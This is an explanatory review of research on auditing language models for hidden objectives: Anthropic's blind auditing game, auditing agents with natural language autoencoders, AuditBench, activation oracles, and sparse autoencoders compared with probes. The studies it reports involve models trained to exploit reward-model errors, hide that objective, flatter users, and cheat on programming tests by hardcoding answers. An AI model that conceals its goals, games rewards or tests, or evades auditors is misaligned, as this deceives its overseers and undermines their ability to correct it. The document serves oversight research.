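*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people trust a language model's answers. Participants read answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The explanations were the model's own justifications, not accounts of its internal workings, and participants judged correctness instead of predicting outputs. But a fluent account of a network's internal state could easily make readers overconfident too.

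### A model with a hidden objective

Predicting outputs is a narrow use of an explanation. An auditor may need to find out why a model behaves oddly without knowing what to look for. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), based on a paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind test of this task.

Companies train chatbots partly by rewarding responses that get high scores from a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through fictional documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. Since the 52 behaviours had nothing else in common, the researchers concluded that the model had a general objective of getting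 high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. After each team had finished an open-ended investigation, the researchers told it about one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to identify the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

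The three teams with full access succeeded. Each found the small part of the training data that described the errors, and could then read the list or ask the model for it. The fourth team failed without access to the data, which Anthropic describes as crucial. But that team also lacked the weights it would have needed to use sparse autoencoders, so the result doesn't show how much each restriction mattered. Because there were only four teams, the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance.

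Behavioural tests gave several clues. The model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors wrote the beginning of its answer as if it were a private note, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. It also concealed less when the researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation, which its concealment training had not covered.

The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, and one researcher found the crucial data in 90 minutes. They gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One of these features was most active on training documents about errors in reward models.

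The researchers could have found the documents without looking inside the model, although the features had seemed to expose something the model was hiding. They later entered the same sentence into a search engine that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the documents equally well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

Sparse autoencoders did better when starting from an ordinary request. A search based on an omelette recipe with chocolate returned only other recipes. But while the model wrote the recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking, and switching them on or off affected whether it added chocolate. This is better evidence that interpretability made its own contribution, because it connected an innocent-looking response to its cause. However, the researchers already knew the answer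 when they made this comparison, so it doesn't show that a blind team would have noticed the right feature.

### Giving the same task to an agent

Human teams can play the game only once, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave it to an AI agent. The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

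According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the 2025 agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained without the fictional documents. This is a problem for real audits, because the data that caused a fault may be rare or unknown.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the test with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders they had trained only on general data. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. Without access to the target model's training data, agents with an NLA found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

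In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanations described this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but the agents could not use any of its features to connect the chocolate to reward models.

Training data could still be more useful than an NLA. Agents that could search only the part of the data containing the fictional documents often found them almost immediately, and adding an NLA gave no benefit. Agents did worse when they could search all the data, because they expected the fault to come from the later stages of training and looked there first. An NLA raised the success rate in that condition.

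Some features of the experiment favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model errors. Explanations from an NLA for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target model, so it may already have contained information about the fictional documents. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to credit evidence from inside the model, though with good reason, since the earlier scheme had undervalued it.

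A 12% success rate may be enough for a first search. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.88¹⁰) of producing at least one success. But the auditor would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need another way to tell which to believe.

NLAs have also had mixed results when used to compare a model with its fine-tuned version, a copy given further training. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer the difference between the two models' activations. The resulting text named the secret word for most models trained to conceal one. On the harder task of finding models whose narrow training had caused much broader misbehaviour, the NLAs beat a method that used only outputs but did not beat the best existing methods for comparing models.

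### AuditBench

A single model with one objective is a narrow basis for choosing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents about it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, and for half of them used a stronger method that also penalised examples of confessions.

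The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right, so it could sometimes succeed by naming a common fault such as flattery. The comparison with chat alone is therefore more informative than the success rates.

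| Addition to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
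| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's activations. Continuing raw text worked particularly well on models trained on documents, succeeding over 80% of the time. These models had learned their behaviour from raw text, so the tool suited their training and may do less well on other models.

Five tools read or changed the model's activations: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into predictions of the next token. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering lowered the rate by 11 points, while the other four tools averaged about 51%. On models with the stronger training, the five tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

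The models hardest to audit were those trained on conversations, with the stronger training. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone on them, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one kind of training could give false confidence in a tool. They don't know which kind produces models most like future ones with unintended faults.

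### Why useful evidence can go to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could provide good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that agents underused the tools. In two-thirds of the attempts where the agent could continue raw text without a helper model, it never tried. When it could write the start of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

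Tools could also distract the agents. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those. Agents that read Petri's records asked the model roughly a third as many questions as agents that could only chat with it, and half of those that read the records used their questions to follow up ideas from them, such as self-preservation.

Even relevant evidence didn't always lead the agents to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its sparse features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. An auditor who already knew about the cheating would have seen the connection, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. This is a serious weakness in tests that check only whether a tool's output contains evidence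 of a known behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders had one of their best results in the benchmark on a model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism towards regulating AI. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts. With sparse features, which included several about regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the tools with helper models. But the researchers had used this model and 11 others to refine their tools, so the results may be better than they would be on a new model.

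Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the researchers expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. A better agent might use each tool more sensibly, but it would also get more out of ordinary chat, so it is hard to predict whether interpretability would contribute more.

### Activation oracles on controlled tasks

Activation oracles were among the more useful internal tools in AuditBench, and Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles matched or beat specialised tools on most of their own tasks. Jakkli and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. Like Li and colleagues, they suspected that oracles often answer from the text or from their own knowledge, so they designed three tasks in which the nearby text would not help. The oracles did no better than chance, or only slightly better, on all three.

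*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an informal report of the experiments, describes a task in which the oracle had to distinguish ordinary cases from ones where a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer but the model's written reasoning never mentioned the user. The oracle scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier trained on the same activations scored 0.77, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers tested the classifier on its own training data.

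Another task used pairs of problems in which one version lacked essential information, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers took activations from identical, neutral phrases in the model's responses to the two versions and gave them to the oracle, so any difference in its answers had to come from the activations. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing.

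In the third, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model gave it. It kept suggesting the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369.

The oracles did better at detecting small artificial changes to a model's activations, a task closer to their training. When the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, an oracle detected the change before another language model could detect any difference in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes new training data designed to make copying from nearby text less useful, which modestly reduced vagueness and false statements.

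These results are compatible with AuditBench because the agent there needed only a lead, which it could check by questioning the model. A lead is just as useful if the oracle got it from nearby text. In the controlled tasks, the oracle's answer had to describe the model's internal state correctly. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is hiding something, and can't check the answer any other way, also needs that description to be correct.

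### Sparse autoencoders against probes

When an auditor already knows what to look for, there is a much simpler tool. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations labelled as containing a concept or not. The usual kind computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Researchers can train the same kind of classifier on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. In principle, this should help when there are few examples or some have the wrong label, because the autoencoder has already separated the concepts.

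*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with other methods on 113 datasets, including under conditions of scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs. The sparse-feature probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets. But when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset without looking at the test results, adding these probes to the available methods gave no consistent improvement.

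A team at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025 for detecting harmful requests. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. A single sparse feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information that the ordinary probe could use. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

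Some of the evidence is positive. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that probes on sparse features outperformed ordinary probes. It recommends sparse-feature probes when little computing power is available for each input, and otherwise a probe trained on activations from a model that has first read a question about the concept.

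In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied to the negative results. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so it can only detect something the researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and a researcher can look through its features for concepts they didn't expect. Its failure to beat probes at detection is therefore weak evidence about its value for discovery.

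The distinction is right, but the auditing experiments only weakly support the claim about discovery. In the original game, sparse features helped the fastest team find the cause, although a text search could have done the same. In the later version, an autoencoder trained on general data revealed the chocolate but not the reason for it. Researchers can discover a concept this way only if the autoencoder has learned a feature for it, and a rare hidden objective may never appear in its training data.
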